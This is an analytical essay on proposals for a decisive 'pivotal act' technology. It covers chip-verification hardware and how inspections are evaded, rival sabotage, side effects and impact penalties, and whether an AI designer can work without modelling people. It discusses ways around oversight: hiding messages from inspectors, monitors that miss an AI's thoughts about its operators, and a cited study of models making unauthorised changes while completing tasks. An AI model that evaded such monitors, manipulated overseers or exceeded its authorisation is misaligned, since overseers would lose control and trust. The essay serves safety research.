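Among the candidates for a decisive technology, the work on verifying limits on AI chips is the most serious attempt to specify hardware that can withstand a thinking opponent. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) points out that monitoring a treaty requires a threat model in which the chip's own users may be the attackers, with strong economic or military reasons to cheat.

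One group of designs is called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG. Each AI chip gets a second processor, which checks the chip's activity against agreed rules, and a sealed enclosure to protect both from tampering. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) says the devices would have to resist tampering even by states.

Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, turned this into 25 design goals. Many of these are ordinary engineering, such as compatibility with standard racks and cooling systems. They roughly guess that buyers would accept an extra cost of 1% to 2% in typical circumstances, 5% to satisfy regulations and 20% with high-level political support. They also list six kinds of attack:

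- exploiting flaws in the firmware
- exploiting badly specified rules, for instance by disguising a forbidden workload as a permitted one
- physically altering the device
- using a backdoor that somebody planted during design or manufacture
- secretly rewiring a cluster of chips
- stealing the keys that authorise the devices

Petrie and Aarne distinguish covert adversaries, who cheat only if they expect to escape notice, from overt ones, who break an agreement openly. An enclosure that shows signs of tampering an inspector can find later is enough against a covert adversary, but against an overt one the device has to disable the chip before the owner can get past the controls. The methods they consider for this include releasing a surge of voltage into the chip and igniting a reactive material on its surface.

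They consider security sufficient when circumvention costs more than it is worth to most actors in most circumstances. They also report that states can probably defeat the best enclosures available today, and that the cost per device, the number this rule most depends on, is difficult to estimate. *AI Security Priorities* cites leading firms' estimates that developing hardware that resists states would take 18 months to 4 years.

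States might also help design the devices, since none would trust hardware that its rivals had designed alone. Petrie and Aarne worry that a participating government could steer an enclosure towards a design vulnerable to a particular kind of laser attack. None of the three methods deals easily with an adversary who helps write the specification.

Work published in 2026 mostly responds by lowering the requirements for hardware. Ansari sorts adversaries into companies that want to avoid rules, well-funded non-state groups, and states. A state's laboratory can cut open a chip and alter its circuits, but doing this to thousands of chips one at a time is economically implausible. A backdoor planted at the factory is more worrying because it would be in every chip in a production run. Ansari concludes that devices need not be tamper-proof as long as tampering by a state leaves evidence, and that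 nuclear inspectors already work to this standard.

People can calculate how much inspection such a standard requires. The working draft *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* uses a rule for covert adversaries, who are deterred when

probability of detection × cost of being caught > gain from cheating

Suppose that being caught would cost a state $20 billion and cheating would gain it $1 billion. The probability of detection has to exceed 5% to deter it. If the state has to alter 1% of its chips to gain anything, and an inspector always recognises an altered chip, examining 6 chips at random is enough. If the gain is $15 billion, the probability has to exceed 75%, and the inspector has to examine 138 chips. If the gain is more than $20 billion, even inspecting every chip would not deter the state. A government that expects a secret AI project to give it lasting control over its rivals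 might think the gain exceeds any penalty they could impose.

A mismatch in the records could come from cheating, a software fault or a stray cosmic ray. If inspectors excuse every mismatch, a cheat can blame the equipment, but if they treat every mismatch as a violation, the treaty will soon collapse. The draft calls for an agreed procedure to distinguish cheating from innocent errors but does not supply one.

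*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the kind of specification the proposal needs. In its design, a device on every cable between an AI data centre and the outside world computes fingerprints of all the data that passes. A fingerprint is a short code that changes if anything in the data changes. The device sends only the fingerprints to the inspectors, while the owner stores the data. Inspectors can later pick fingerprints at random and require the owner to submit the matching data to a secure facility for checking. If the owner has misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of catching at least one false record.

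An owner could still hide messages in the fields of a network packet that the sender may fill in freely. The device overwrites those fields with random numbers that the two sides generate jointly, so neither can choose them. The owner can watch the inspectors' cable through a passive optical splitter, which contains no processor, to confirm that only correct fingerprints leave. Neither side has to trust a chip that the other supplied. According to *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, this avoids a problem that nuclear arms controllers have worked on for three decades and solved only for the simplest chips.

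Cankaya and colleagues list their requirements, assumptions and exclusions, which shows what people have to secure by other means. They assume that somebody guards the building and that every signal passes through the device. They leave open how to detect hidden transmitters, which computations to allow and whether the owner has other chips elsewhere. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months, so nobody would need a powerful AI to design it.

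Undeclared chips may be the hardest of these to deal with. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides enforcement into watching declared chips, tracking new ones and finding hidden ones. As the number of chips needed for a violation falls, finding hidden chips becomes impractical first. The other two tasks remain feasible in its analysis, partly because so few factories can make advanced chips. Satellites reliably detect data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 advanced chips, but may miss smaller ones. At the rate of algorithmic progress that Ngo cited, a training run that now needs that many chips would, within a few years, need far fewer than satellites can reliably detect.

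They also cite Epoch AI's count of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips, which traces 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Of the rest, 1.1 million are in Chinese hands and 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Improving a device does not help with chips that never receive one.

Ansari finds that the mechanisms a treaty would need most are the least mature. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* reports that FlexHEG devices are not ready for deployment, that no projects are active and that progress seems to have stalled. The threat models are further along than the hardware, which is encouraging for the proposal in one respect, because people have described a hostile state in terms an engineer can use. To do so, they relied on guarded buildings, inspectors and a tolerance for small leaks, all of which require the chip owner's government to agree. The builders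 of a GPU-melting machine would not have that agreement.

### Rivals who act before deployment

Opponents may respond to the plan to build the hardware as well as to the hardware once it exists. A specification for the hardware's behaviour does not cover their responses to the plan.

In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch explains why an institution can do harm merely by intending a pivotal act. If a laboratory intends to burn everyone else's GPUs, other laboratories will fear that it is about to destroy the world by mistake, and they will hurry to carry out a pivotal act of their own first. The laboratory must also hire people willing to violate property rights and national borders. Its chief executive would have to wonder whether one of them might leave with a copy of the AI and use it against the company.

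Critch's example of a change shared among many institutions is an "AI immune system". States and companies would separately secure the internet and install electromagnetic pulse emitters to shut down equipment that seems to be running a rogue AI.

Yudkowsky replied that this sounds less frightening only because it is vague. He asked who would run the emitters, how they would monitor every computer in the world and what would happen to countries that refused. He had said "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how frightening such acts are. His criticism of the immune system is fair, but it does not answer Critch's claim about rivals, because a frank description of a frightening plan will, if anything, alarm them more.

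A stronger reply compares a single act with worldwide agreement. Governments have not managed to ban research that makes viruses more dangerous, although that danger is easier to understand than the danger from AI and less money is at stake. If worldwide agreement is that unlikely, a single act might have better odds even after rivals react to it. Critch's argument does not show otherwise, because it lists the drawbacks of a single act without estimating the chances of both approaches. But defenders of a single act also need to estimate how much the reaction would lower its chances, and they have not done so.

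Another possible reply is that a team does not need to announce anything, because it could wait to decide on a pivotal act until its AI could design the hardware. Rivals would then get no early warning, but if they thought any leading laboratory might do this, they would have reason to fear all of them. The proposal adds another difficulty because it requires people to write down what the hardware should do. A leaked document specifying a machine to melt 99.9% of the world's GPUs would be strong evidence of intent.

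States can attack a rival's project as well as race it. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a state will sabotage a rival that is nearing dominance through AI, because it would see the rival's success as too dangerous to allow. They expect the sabotage to start with espionage and covert cyberattacks, like the Stuxnet attack on Iran's uranium centrifuges, and to escalate if necessary to physical attacks on data centres. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence. On this view, a project to build a decisive technology would be a target long before it had anything to deploy.

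The analogy has weaknesses. A missile launch is easy to recognise, whereas a state may not know how close a rival's AI is to a dangerous capability, or may find out too late. Sabotage might only delay a project, and its owners could move the work to hidden or fortified sites. An attack on a data centre could also start a war. Hendrycks and his co-authors want states to make the standoff more stable by agreeing which projects would provoke sabotage and by building data centres away from cities.

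These objections mostly concern whether the threat of sabotage would keep the peace. They give someone planning a decisive technology little reason to feel safe, since a state can still attack a project by mistake, or attack too late to prevent an AI but early enough to wreck a factory. The factory is the exposed part of the project because, even with a perfect design from the AI, people would have to order equipment, hire technicians and correct the faults in the first machines, and somebody might notice.

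Suppose rivals have a 5% chance each month of discovering the project. Their chance of discovering it is 71% if building takes two years, but 14% if it takes three months. People could therefore specify a maximum manufacturing time and require that only common equipment be used, and a restricted designer could follow both requirements without knowing the reason for them. This would reduce the risk of sabotage, but it would make Critch's problem worse. Rivals who learned that somebody had asked for a machine that could be built quickly and discreetly would reasonably expect a surprise attack.

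Verification hardware provokes much less of this reaction, because governments would install it openly and by agreement. But they would have to reach that agreement first, and any state that expected to win the race without one would have a reason to stall.

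## Side effects

A *side effect* is a change that the hardware causes and that nobody wrote into R. Hardware can withstand every adversary, do exactly what people asked and still cause terrible harm through side effects. The test of a specification does not rule this out, because R contains only what people thought to put in it. For example, R might require the hardware to end the acute risk period but not to leave cities with their water supply, which people presumably also want.

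A skilled designer makes such omissions more dangerous, because it searches for the design with the best score, and the score covers only the quantities in the specification. Suppose one design would melt 99.90% of the target chips, and another would melt 99.91% but also poison a river. If the specification is to melt as many chips as possible and leaves out rivers, the designer picks the second. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early survey of research problems, notes that an objective covering one aspect of the environment may imply indifference to the rest. A designer with no malice, and complete honesty about its work, would still make this choice.

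### The Outcome Pump

Yudkowsky's essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* illustrates side effects with the Outcome Pump, an imaginary device with a tiny time machine inside. The user describes an outcome, and the device resets time until that outcome occurs.

A user in a wheelchair wants to get their mother out of a burning building. The pump does not accept instructions in English, so the user identifies her in a photograph and sets the pump to make a reset less likely the further she gets from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the air. The pump has a button to press if the user regrets the outcome, but a burning beam crushes the user before they can press it.

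If the user forbids explosions, the mother falls from a window and breaks her neck. Each new rule prevents one bad outcome and leaves the others possible. The user would also have to decide how badly she may be burned, and whether saving her is worth the life of a dog or a stranger. Yudkowsky concludes that no wish is safe unless it includes an entire human morality.

In a note added in May 2024, he complained that people misread the essay as a claim that AI would be unable to understand human values. His point was about how much information it takes to specify what people want. This distinction matters for most AI systems, since a language model has already learned that the mother should survive. It helps much less with a restricted designer, because its developers have deliberately kept it from learning about people.

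The story also depends on a poor choice of target. Suppose that firefighters had a 10% chance of saving the mother, and that an explosion had a one-in-a-million chance of throwing her clear. If the user accepts any outcome in which she is 100 metres away after twenty minutes, a rescue is 100,000 times as likely as the explosion. The danger arises when the user instead rewards every extra metre. A specification with tolerances is more like the first request, since any result within the range will do. But this remedy works only if the ordinary ways of getting the result are harmless, and there are no ordinary ways of melting all the world's GPUs.

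### Effects of the device and effects through people

Some side effects follow from the physics of the device. Others happen because people notice it, react to it or depend on what it destroys. The table gives examples for the GPU-melting machines, using invented figures.

| Side effect | What people could put in the specification | What this leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Heat | Nothing more than 1 cm from the chip exceeds 60 °C | Materials that are dangerous at lower temperatures |
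| Toxicity | Residues stay below a safe dose for each listed substance | New substances that nobody has tested |
| Range | Machines stop working outside a stated area | Errors in locating the boundary |
| Lifetime | Every machine breaks down within 30 days | Machines that outlast the limit |
| Copying | No line of machines exceeds 40 generations | Errors in the counter |
| Panic | Machines are silent and too small to see | News of what they have done |
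| Lost services | Machines spare chips in hospitals | How to recognise those chips, and owners who move AI training into hospitals |
| Retaliation | Nothing useful | What governments decide to do |

A restricted designer could respect the first five limits, though those limits need their own tolerances. If the number of machines starts at one and doubles for 40 generations, there will be about 1.1 trillion. If the counter fails in one copy in a billion, about 1,100 machines will be able to keep copying themselves. To reduce the chance of even one such failure to about 1%, people would have to require a failure rate of one in 100 trillion.

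To predict toxicity, the designer needs some knowledge of humans, but only of their bodies. Developers could teach it how a molecule damages a liver without teaching it how a government responds to an attack, so withholding knowledge of human behavior need not make it overlook toxic effects.

The last three rows are different. The designer can make a machine silent, but it cannot work out that silence might reduce panic, or that secrecy might make the panic worse when the news gets out. People have to make that judgement and translate it into physical requirements. Retaliation can come after deployment as well as before it, and it depends on how a government interprets the act, which people cannot express as a number for an engineer.

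### A general rule against changing the world

Since people will probably forget something, researchers have tried to replace the list with one rule against changing the world more than a task requires. They call this an *impact measure*. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, show that most versions have the same form:

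score = task reward − λ × distance from the baseline

The baseline is the state the world would otherwise be in, and λ sets how heavily a departure from it counts.

*Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017) uses as its baseline the world in which nobody ever switched the AI on. The paper proposes describing the world with millions or billions of varied quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing prices on the Shanghai stock exchange. An AI could hardly take over the world without changing some of them. The penalty is the largest difference the AI makes to the probability of any combination of these quantities' values.

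A low-impact AI could hardly perform a pivotal act. In one example from "Low Impact Artificial Intelligences", an asteroid is heading for Earth, and a low-impact AI will not aim the laser that could deflect it. The paper's workaround uses two AIs. Each calculates one of the laser's coordinates and considers only the case in which the other AI is switched off. The laser would miss in that case, so a correct answer would change nothing and carries no penalty. Both AIs are in fact on, and both answer correctly, so the laser hits the asteroid.

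Armstrong and Levinstein also consider exempting the AI's message, which for a restricted designer is the blueprint, from the penalty. The penalty would still discourage the AI from influencing the world in other ways, but they accept that the message itself could be very dangerous. To control the hardware's side effects, people would have to apply the measure to the hardware, by having the designer compare a world that contains the hardware with one that does not.

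*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) measures lost options instead. It compares how easily a robot can reach each possible state from its actual situation with how easily it could from the baseline, and averages the losses in reachability. If the robot pushes a box into a corner, it can never get the box out, so every state with the box elsewhere becomes unreachable and the penalty is large.

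Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, extended this idea from states to goals. Their method, *attainable utility preservation*, scores an action *a* as

score(*a*) = T(*a*) − λ × Σ |Qᵢ(*a*) − Qᵢ(nothing)| ÷ Σ Qᵢ(nothing)

T(*a*) is the reward for the task. Qᵢ(*a*) is how well the robot could do at some other goal *i* after taking action *a*, and "nothing" means doing nothing. The formula counts gains as well as losses, so the robot has a reason not to disable its off switch to gain more options.

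Suppose a robot must disable a data centre's AI chips. It can burn the building down or cut the chips one at a time, which is slower and earns slightly less reward. The other goals are storing goods there, keeping hospital records on the ordinary processors, and training an AI. The figures are invented, except λ = 0.67, the default in the experiments.

| Action | Task reward | Storing goods | Keeping records | Training an AI | Score |
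|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Burn the building | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Cut the chips | 0.9 | 10 | 9 | 0 | 0.65 |

The robot cuts the chips, as people would want, for any λ between about 0.16 and 2.45. At lower values it burns the building, and at higher values it does nothing.

But 10 of the 11 points lost by cutting the chips come from the intended effect. If AI training is worth 100 in the baseline instead of 10, the safe range shrinks to between about 0.63 and 1.07. At 170 there is no safe range, and the robot either burns the building or stays still. Armstrong and Levinstein warned that somebody who slowly turned down the penalty might go straight from an idle AI to a dangerous one. The example suggests that this is more likely when the intended effect is large compared with the side effects, as it would be for any pivotal act.

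People could exempt the intended effect by leaving AI training out of the list of goals. They would then have to say which consequences of stopping that training are intended, including what happens to the companies and services that relied on it.

### What the experiments found

Most early tests used puzzles on small grids. Turner and colleagues used five, which tested whether a robot would avoid wedging a crate in a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its off switch, undoing a rescue, and interfering with a pallet already on its way to someone. With 30 randomly generated goals, the full method passed all five tests. In a parameter sweep, a simpler version needed only five random goals to behave well. This supports the idea that actions that ruin one goal tend to ruin many others, so people may not have to name the right goals in advance.

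The failures in the puzzles came mainly from the choice of baseline. In one puzzle, the robot earns a reward for lifting a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken if the robot had never acted, so an intact vase counts as a departure from the baseline. Under several versions of the penalty, the robot took the vase off, collected its reward and put the vase back on the belt. Under the same kind of penalty, a system that stopped a dangerous AI project might have a reason to let the project restart.

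Using the starting state as the baseline causes a different problem. Krakovna and colleagues built a puzzle in which a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer. A robot penalised for irreversible changes removed the dish to stop the customer from eating it.

Both groups obtained better results by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment. The robot then leaves the rescued vase off the belt, but it also loses the incentive to clean up after itself. For example, if it opens the front door to go shopping, it is penalized immediately for the vase that the wind will knock over, and it gains nothing by closing the door. Lindner and colleagues concluded that nobody had found a baseline that permits the good kind of undoing and prevents the bad kind.

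*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested a method for reducing side effects in a game with billions of possible states, where a robot builds or removes patterns of living cells. In the most changeable version of the game, the method earned 11% more reward than an ordinary learning program and caused 61% fewer side effects. In another version, it reduced side effects by only about a quarter. When the method's penalty was strong enough, the robot stopped moving.

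A measure of size can also favour the wrong kind of change. Lindner and colleagues describe a chemical plant whose AI has to minimise the mass of its waste. The AI would choose a process that releases a little poison over one that releases a larger mass of oxygen. Changing λ does not help, because the measure depends only on mass.

Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, still found a formal definition of low impact elusive. More recent work relies more on outside judgement. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, keep the form of attainable utility preservation but replace the robot's other goals with scores from overseers, which can be smaller AI models. They also adjust λ during use:

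new λ = old λ + η × (loss − α)

The loss is between 0 and 1, α is the average loss people will tolerate, and η sets the size of each adjustment. The system becomes more cautious after a harmful action and less cautious after a safe one. The rate of violations stayed close to the chosen target on coding tasks and text-based games.

This is probably the most practical version so far for an AI that takes thousands of small actions. It offers little protection for a decisive technology, because the system learns from harm that has already happened and the guarantee concerns a long-run average, which doesn't cover a single deployment of self-copying machines.

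### How much of the baseline is about people

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that side-effect methods typically measure departures from what would have happened if the AI had done nothing. It is easy to forecast what would have happened in a grid puzzle. Krakovna and colleagues gave their robots a perfect model of the results of inaction. The person in the puzzle paces back and forth, and the robot can treat them as a moving object. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli write that their method does not assume or model another agent.

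For a decisive technology, a baseline of "what would have happened" includes the whole race to build AI. If the proposal is right, the world without the hardware may well end in disaster, so preventing the disaster is the largest possible departure from that baseline. If the baseline is today's world instead, the designer has to keep things as they are while companies build more chips and governments make new laws. Either way, somebody has to predict what people will do both with and without the hardware.

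A restricted designer could still apply a narrower measure of side effects. People might limit it to physical quantities, such as temperature, dust and air composition, within ten metres of the machine during the first hour. The designer could forecast these with physics alone, and the measure might catch a chemical reaction that nobody had thought to forbid. However, it would miss later effects, such as a hospital closing the following week.

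*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* said in 2016 that researchers were far from practical systems with a rich enough model of the world to avoid side effects in general. Language models now contain far more knowledge about the world, but a design AI trained without text about people lacks much of the knowledge that made the problem easier.

Developers could also reduce the risk by making the designer less capable. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) finds that this lowers the danger from a badly specified objective but also limits how much value the AI can produce. If human engineers cannot design the hardware themselves, developers cannot reduce the designer's capability much before it becomes useless.

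### Stuxnet

Stuxnet, the computer program that sabotaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, shows how far narrow targeting can limit side effects. It was meant to break particular machines and leave others alone. According to Softpedia's *Stuxnet Possibly Responsible for 1,000 Broken Centrifuges at Natanz*, it acted only on equipment from two manufacturers, one Finnish and one Iranian, and only when that equipment was running in a way that few industries use.

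Iran replaced about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges at its Natanz plant in late 2009 or early 2010. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, inferred the damage from these replacements. Such centrifuges often break, but Iran replaced more than the analysts expected. *A Fierce Domain*, a history of conflict in cyberspace, describes Iran's public admission of limited damage as out of character for a government that kept its nuclear programme secret.

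The program spread far beyond the plant. By late September 2010 the security company Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers, roughly 40% of them outside Iran. The targeting conditions worked very well at specifying which machines to break, and kept the program from sabotaging equipment at nearly all of these sites, but the computers' owners still had to find and remove it. A limit on copying would have reduced the spread but might have kept the program from reaching its target.

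Stuxnet did less well against its larger aim. The Iran Times reported that Albright and his colleagues later found it had slowed the plant's expansion but had not delayed the build-up of enriched uranium. The loss of centrifuges may have hurt Iran more than it appears from the numbers, since Albright's team thought Iran might have materials for only 12,000 to 15,000.

The political effects are harder to measure. In 2016 American prosecutors charged seven Iranians with cyberattacks on US banks that had begun in late 2011. Stuxnet may have been one motive, but Iran also faced new sanctions at the time. Sabotage at Natanz continued. In April 2021 the plant lost power, and Zetter's *Sabotage at Iranian Nuclear Plant Was Likely Meant to Permanently Damage Centrifuges* reports that Albright thought the aim was again to destroy centrifuges. Two days after the outage, Iran announced that it would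 enrich uranium to 60%, higher than before. Nobody could have prevented that decision by specifying more carefully which machines to damage.

### When people can list the side effects themselves

A defender of the proposal can reply that people do not need a general rule, because they can list the serious side effects. The Outcome Pump is a weaker argument against this reply than it first appears, because its user asked for an outcome and let the device choose any path to it, while the proposal asks people to specify hardware. Somebody who orders a 12-metre ladder that will hold 200 kilograms has already chosen how the mother will leave the building, and an engineer has few ways to fill that order that would cause an explosion.

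The reply is credible when the order is like one for a ladder. Krakovna and colleagues agree that fixed constraints work well if people know exactly what to avoid. This is most likely when the hardware stays in a closed setting, resembles equipment people have used for years, and does its damage slowly enough for somebody to switch it off.

In such a setting people can go further by listing the changes they permit and treating all others as violations. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) used this approach to test 11 leading AI models, since superseded, on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. The models made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. Many of these runs involved ambiguous requests, where the models had been told to ask before acting. On clear requests, 4.1% of successful runs still included an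 unauthorised change. An AI can pass a test while causing damage elsewhere, and these models did so despite knowing a great deal about people.

The researchers could write a complete list because every possible change was an entry in a small database. People could write a nearly complete list for a sealed device that monitors AI chips. They could permit it to draw up to 50 watts, give off the same amount of heat and send fingerprints of data down one cable, and inspectors could measure all three. People would also have to consider faults in the device that shut down chips a hospital needs, but data centre operators already plan for equipment failures.

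The GPU-melting machines are much closer to a wish. They would act in millions of places their builders had never seen, on chips whose uses the builders could only partly know. People could forbid fires, poisons and endless copying, and a good designer might meet all of these restrictions. But before releasing the machines, people would still have to find out for themselves which hospitals, power grids and payment systems depended on the chips.

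## Whether the designer can do without a strategic model

The third premise is that if people can write a specification that covers conditions of use, adversaries and side effects, a restricted designer can turn it into working hardware without a strategic model. This would be false if the engineering required knowledge of people. It would also be false in practice if any AI good enough at the engineering worked out that knowledge anyway. In their 2021 conversations, Ngo and Yudkowsky argued mostly about the second possibility.

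### How much of the world a scientist has to model

Ngo began by claiming that an AI could excel at mathematics without goals about the world. Yudkowsky found this fairly plausible for proving theorems. He said he would switch to that line of research at once if proving some theorem could save the world, but he knew of no such theorem.

Yudkowsky agreed with Ngo that science is harder than proving theorems because people have to judge the results, whereas a computer can check a proof. He added two reasons. A scientist makes up hypotheses about the real world, so an AI doing science has to model that world. Science also often needs experiments, and choosing one is a form of planning, because the AI has to search for an arrangement of things that will have a particular effect.

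Ngo replied that modelling the world comes in degrees, from physics equations that are barely distinguishable from mathematics to a person moving around in a body. An AI that reads a file of results from a particle collider is much closer to the equations. He thought such an AI could solve scientific problems with very little awareness that it is an AI and that people are training it. Nearly every organism has some model of itself, but he doubted that an AI would develop one unless its training pushed it hard to do so.

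Yudkowsky accepted part of this. He thought an AI that only analysed data it had no influence on would be more dangerous than a theorem prover, but perhaps less dangerous than an AI that ran experiments. However, he could not think of a pivotal act that needed only this ability. He also said that an AI that didn't need a model of itself to do science might still be so close to having one that the model could appear by accident, especially if it helped even slightly with the task.

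In a later conversation, Ngo asked what inventing nanotechnology would involve. Yudkowsky said it would involve throwing away generalisations that had guided earlier answers, finding new ways to represent a problem, and working out which questions to ask. He asked why an AI that could do all this would not also notice that the world contains humans, or notice itself. Ngo said going through these steps made Yudkowsky's position more compelling, though he wasn't sure how much of this came from a vague sense that intelligence is magic.

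An AI needs evidence as well as ability to notice something. However capable it is, it cannot learn who governs France from collider data. Whether the designer can do without a strategic model therefore depends partly on what people show it, and they have to show it the specification.

The answer depends partly on whether all strong engineering draws on the same general reasoning. Yudkowsky argued that it does, citing human history. Our ancestors evolved to be better at chipping handaxes and outwitting one another, and the same brains later built nuclear power plants, although evolution had never selected for building them. Ngo suggested asking how much extra reward a nanotechnology AI would get from modelling humans, compared with getting better at nanotechnology. Developers could try to measure that, which makes it more useful than the analogy with evolution. Yudkowsky accepted that an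 AI might design nanosystems the way a beaver builds dams, by combining a huge number of memorised patterns without seeing the larger picture that includes people. He called this one of the more plausible miracles that could be specified in advance, but he refused to plan on it.

### A planner for hypothetical problems

Ngo next described a planner that receives a situation and a goal and writes a plan but never carries it out. The situation need not be real. He thought this was different from an AI that pursues goals in the situation it is actually in.

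Yudkowsky agreed that such a system makes sense and might be noticeably less dangerous. But given a description of the real world, it produces a plan that works there. In his view, the danger comes from the strength of the search, whether or not the system wants anything. He also doubted that training on hypothetical problems would reliably produce a system concerned only with them. A plan that would kill the operators in an imaginary situation might also kill the actual operators.

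The restricted designer is very close to Ngo's planner. Its specification describes a situation, such as an object in air at 20 °C that has to recognise a chip, and people then build the object in the real world. If the description contains no people, a design gains nothing in the search by deceiving someone, which removes one reason for the search to favour designs that work by manipulating people. This is probably the best argument for the restriction, although the design could still be harmful.

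The argument fails if developers train the designer on people's approval of its designs. The score then depends on a reviewer, so a design that misleads the reviewer can score higher than one that does not. To avoid this, developers would have to score designs by simulation or physical measurement, which is slower and leaves out anything they cannot measure.

Ngo asked whether training could at least get a planner to spend 99% of its time on the problem and only 1% on manipulating the people who would carry out the plan. Yudkowsky answered that an AI that designs nanosystems and spends 1% of its time on how to kill its operators is lethal, and that the share would have to be so small that the AI never finished working out how to do it. If the design takes 10,000 hours, 1% is 100 hours, which is plenty of time to work that out.

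### The alarm

Yudkowsky's own version of the proposal includes an alarm for this purpose. Developers would look inside the AI with whatever tools they had, knowing the tools were imperfect. If the AI began to reason about minds, human or artificial, the alarm would go off and people would shut down the whole line of research. He warned against stopping only the offending train of thought and letting the AI carry on, because eventually one, say the twentieth, would escape detection.

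Suppose the alarm catches 95% of such thoughts, each independently of the others. If people delete each one it catches and let the AI continue until it has had twenty, the chance that at least one gets through is 64%. If they stop at the first alarm, the AI can complete two such thoughts only if the alarm misses both, and the chance of that is 0.25%. The improvement is large, but it depends on the misses being independent, and an alarm that cannot detect a certain kind of thought will miss it every time.

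Shutting down the project in response to an alarm also makes false alarms very damaging. If the design takes a million steps and the alarm goes off wrongly once in 100,000 steps, people should expect about ten false alarms. To have a 90% chance of finishing without one, they need a rate of about one in ten million. They could reach that rate by making the alarm less sensitive, but it would then catch fewer real cases. They would also be under great pressure to explain the first alarm away.

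The alarm would also be hard to build. Developers usually train a detector on examples of what it should detect, and an AI that has never thought about people provides none. They could take examples from an AI that knows about people, but the two AIs might represent minds quite differently. And if the hardware must resist tampering, the designer has to search for attacks on it, as the min-max method requires. A sensitive alarm might go off during that search even if the designer treats the attacks purely as physics.

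One commenter raised a more basic objection in reply to Yudkowsky, asking how anyone knows that the technologies needed for a pivotal act can be designed without thinking about minds. The objection looks right for brain emulation and intelligence enhancement, which raise questions about minds from the start. It is less clearly right for the GPU-melting machines. The commenter thought that blind self-copying machines were obviously possible, but that machines able to seek out computer processors might be much harder. Part of the difficulty is knowing where people put processors and how they might disguise them.

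Verification hardware is the technology best suited to a designer without a strategic model, because its threat models already describe the attacker in physical terms, but it also needs a superhuman designer least.

### Building an AI that has never heard of people

One of several proposals for building such a designer is "STEM AI", which Evan Hubinger included in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020). Developers would train an AI only on problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and inspect its internals to make sure it was not modelling anything else. Such an AI would be much less able to trick people than one with a detailed model of human behaviour. It would also be useless for the many jobs that require understanding people, so commercial developers would have a reason to build something else.

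Yudkowsky considers a narrower version in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, which calls for a worldwide halt. He might exempt AIs trained only to solve problems in biology and biotechnology, provided they were not trained on text from the internet and did not reach the level where they start talking or planning. He would drop the exemption at once if it complicated the halt. The ban on planning is a serious limit because, by his own account, an AI that chooses experiments is already planning.

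*MDL Intelligence Distillation* (Drexler 2015) describes the most detailed scheme, which takes three steps to separate what an AI knows from its ability to learn.

1. Developers take an AI that is able to improve other AIs and have it write the smallest program that can still learn well. The program has to pass tests after receiving suitable lessons. Facts about the world take up space and are easy to teach later, so the smallest program leaves them out.
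2. People teach copies of this program from a curriculum they have checked, for example the structures, heat flow and aerodynamics needed for a hypersonic aircraft.
3. Each new task starts from a saved copy, so the AI carries nothing over from the previous one.

MDL stands for minimum description length, the measure of size in the first step. People would tell a separate program what they wanted, and it would give the designer only a formal and essentially physical description of the task. They could also let the designer keep a catalogue of past designs, so that it would still learn about engineering.

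Drexler argues that some knowledge cannot be guessed. A learner that has never met a language cannot work out its vocabulary, because nothing else determines which sounds mean what, and the same is true of most history. But even a learner taught as little as possible would keep whatever mathematics, logic and computer science it needed, and game theory is mathematics. Such a designer could therefore work out how two opponents with conflicting aims should behave, even though it could not know that China exists.

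The scheme has two other weak points. First, it needs an AI that can already improve other AIs by rewriting them, which is the kind of system many people consider too dangerous to run. Drexler assumes that developers will reach this stage before AIs become dangerous agents, or that they can go back to an earlier saved version and reach it from there. Second, a very good learner can infer a great deal from a few clues, even if it knows almost nothing to begin with. Drexler concedes that it may be extraordinarily hard to judge how much such a learner could infer, and that circuit design and strategic planning lie on one continuum.

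### What experiments show about ignorance

Developers have since tested whether they can keep a language model ignorant of a subject. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents related to biological weapons from the training data, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). Their stricter filter discarded every document that contained at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the main training set. The models did no better than chance on one version of a test about the subject, and the researchers saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects. The models also resisted learning the subject during up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of relevant text, more than ten times what earlier safeguards had withstood.

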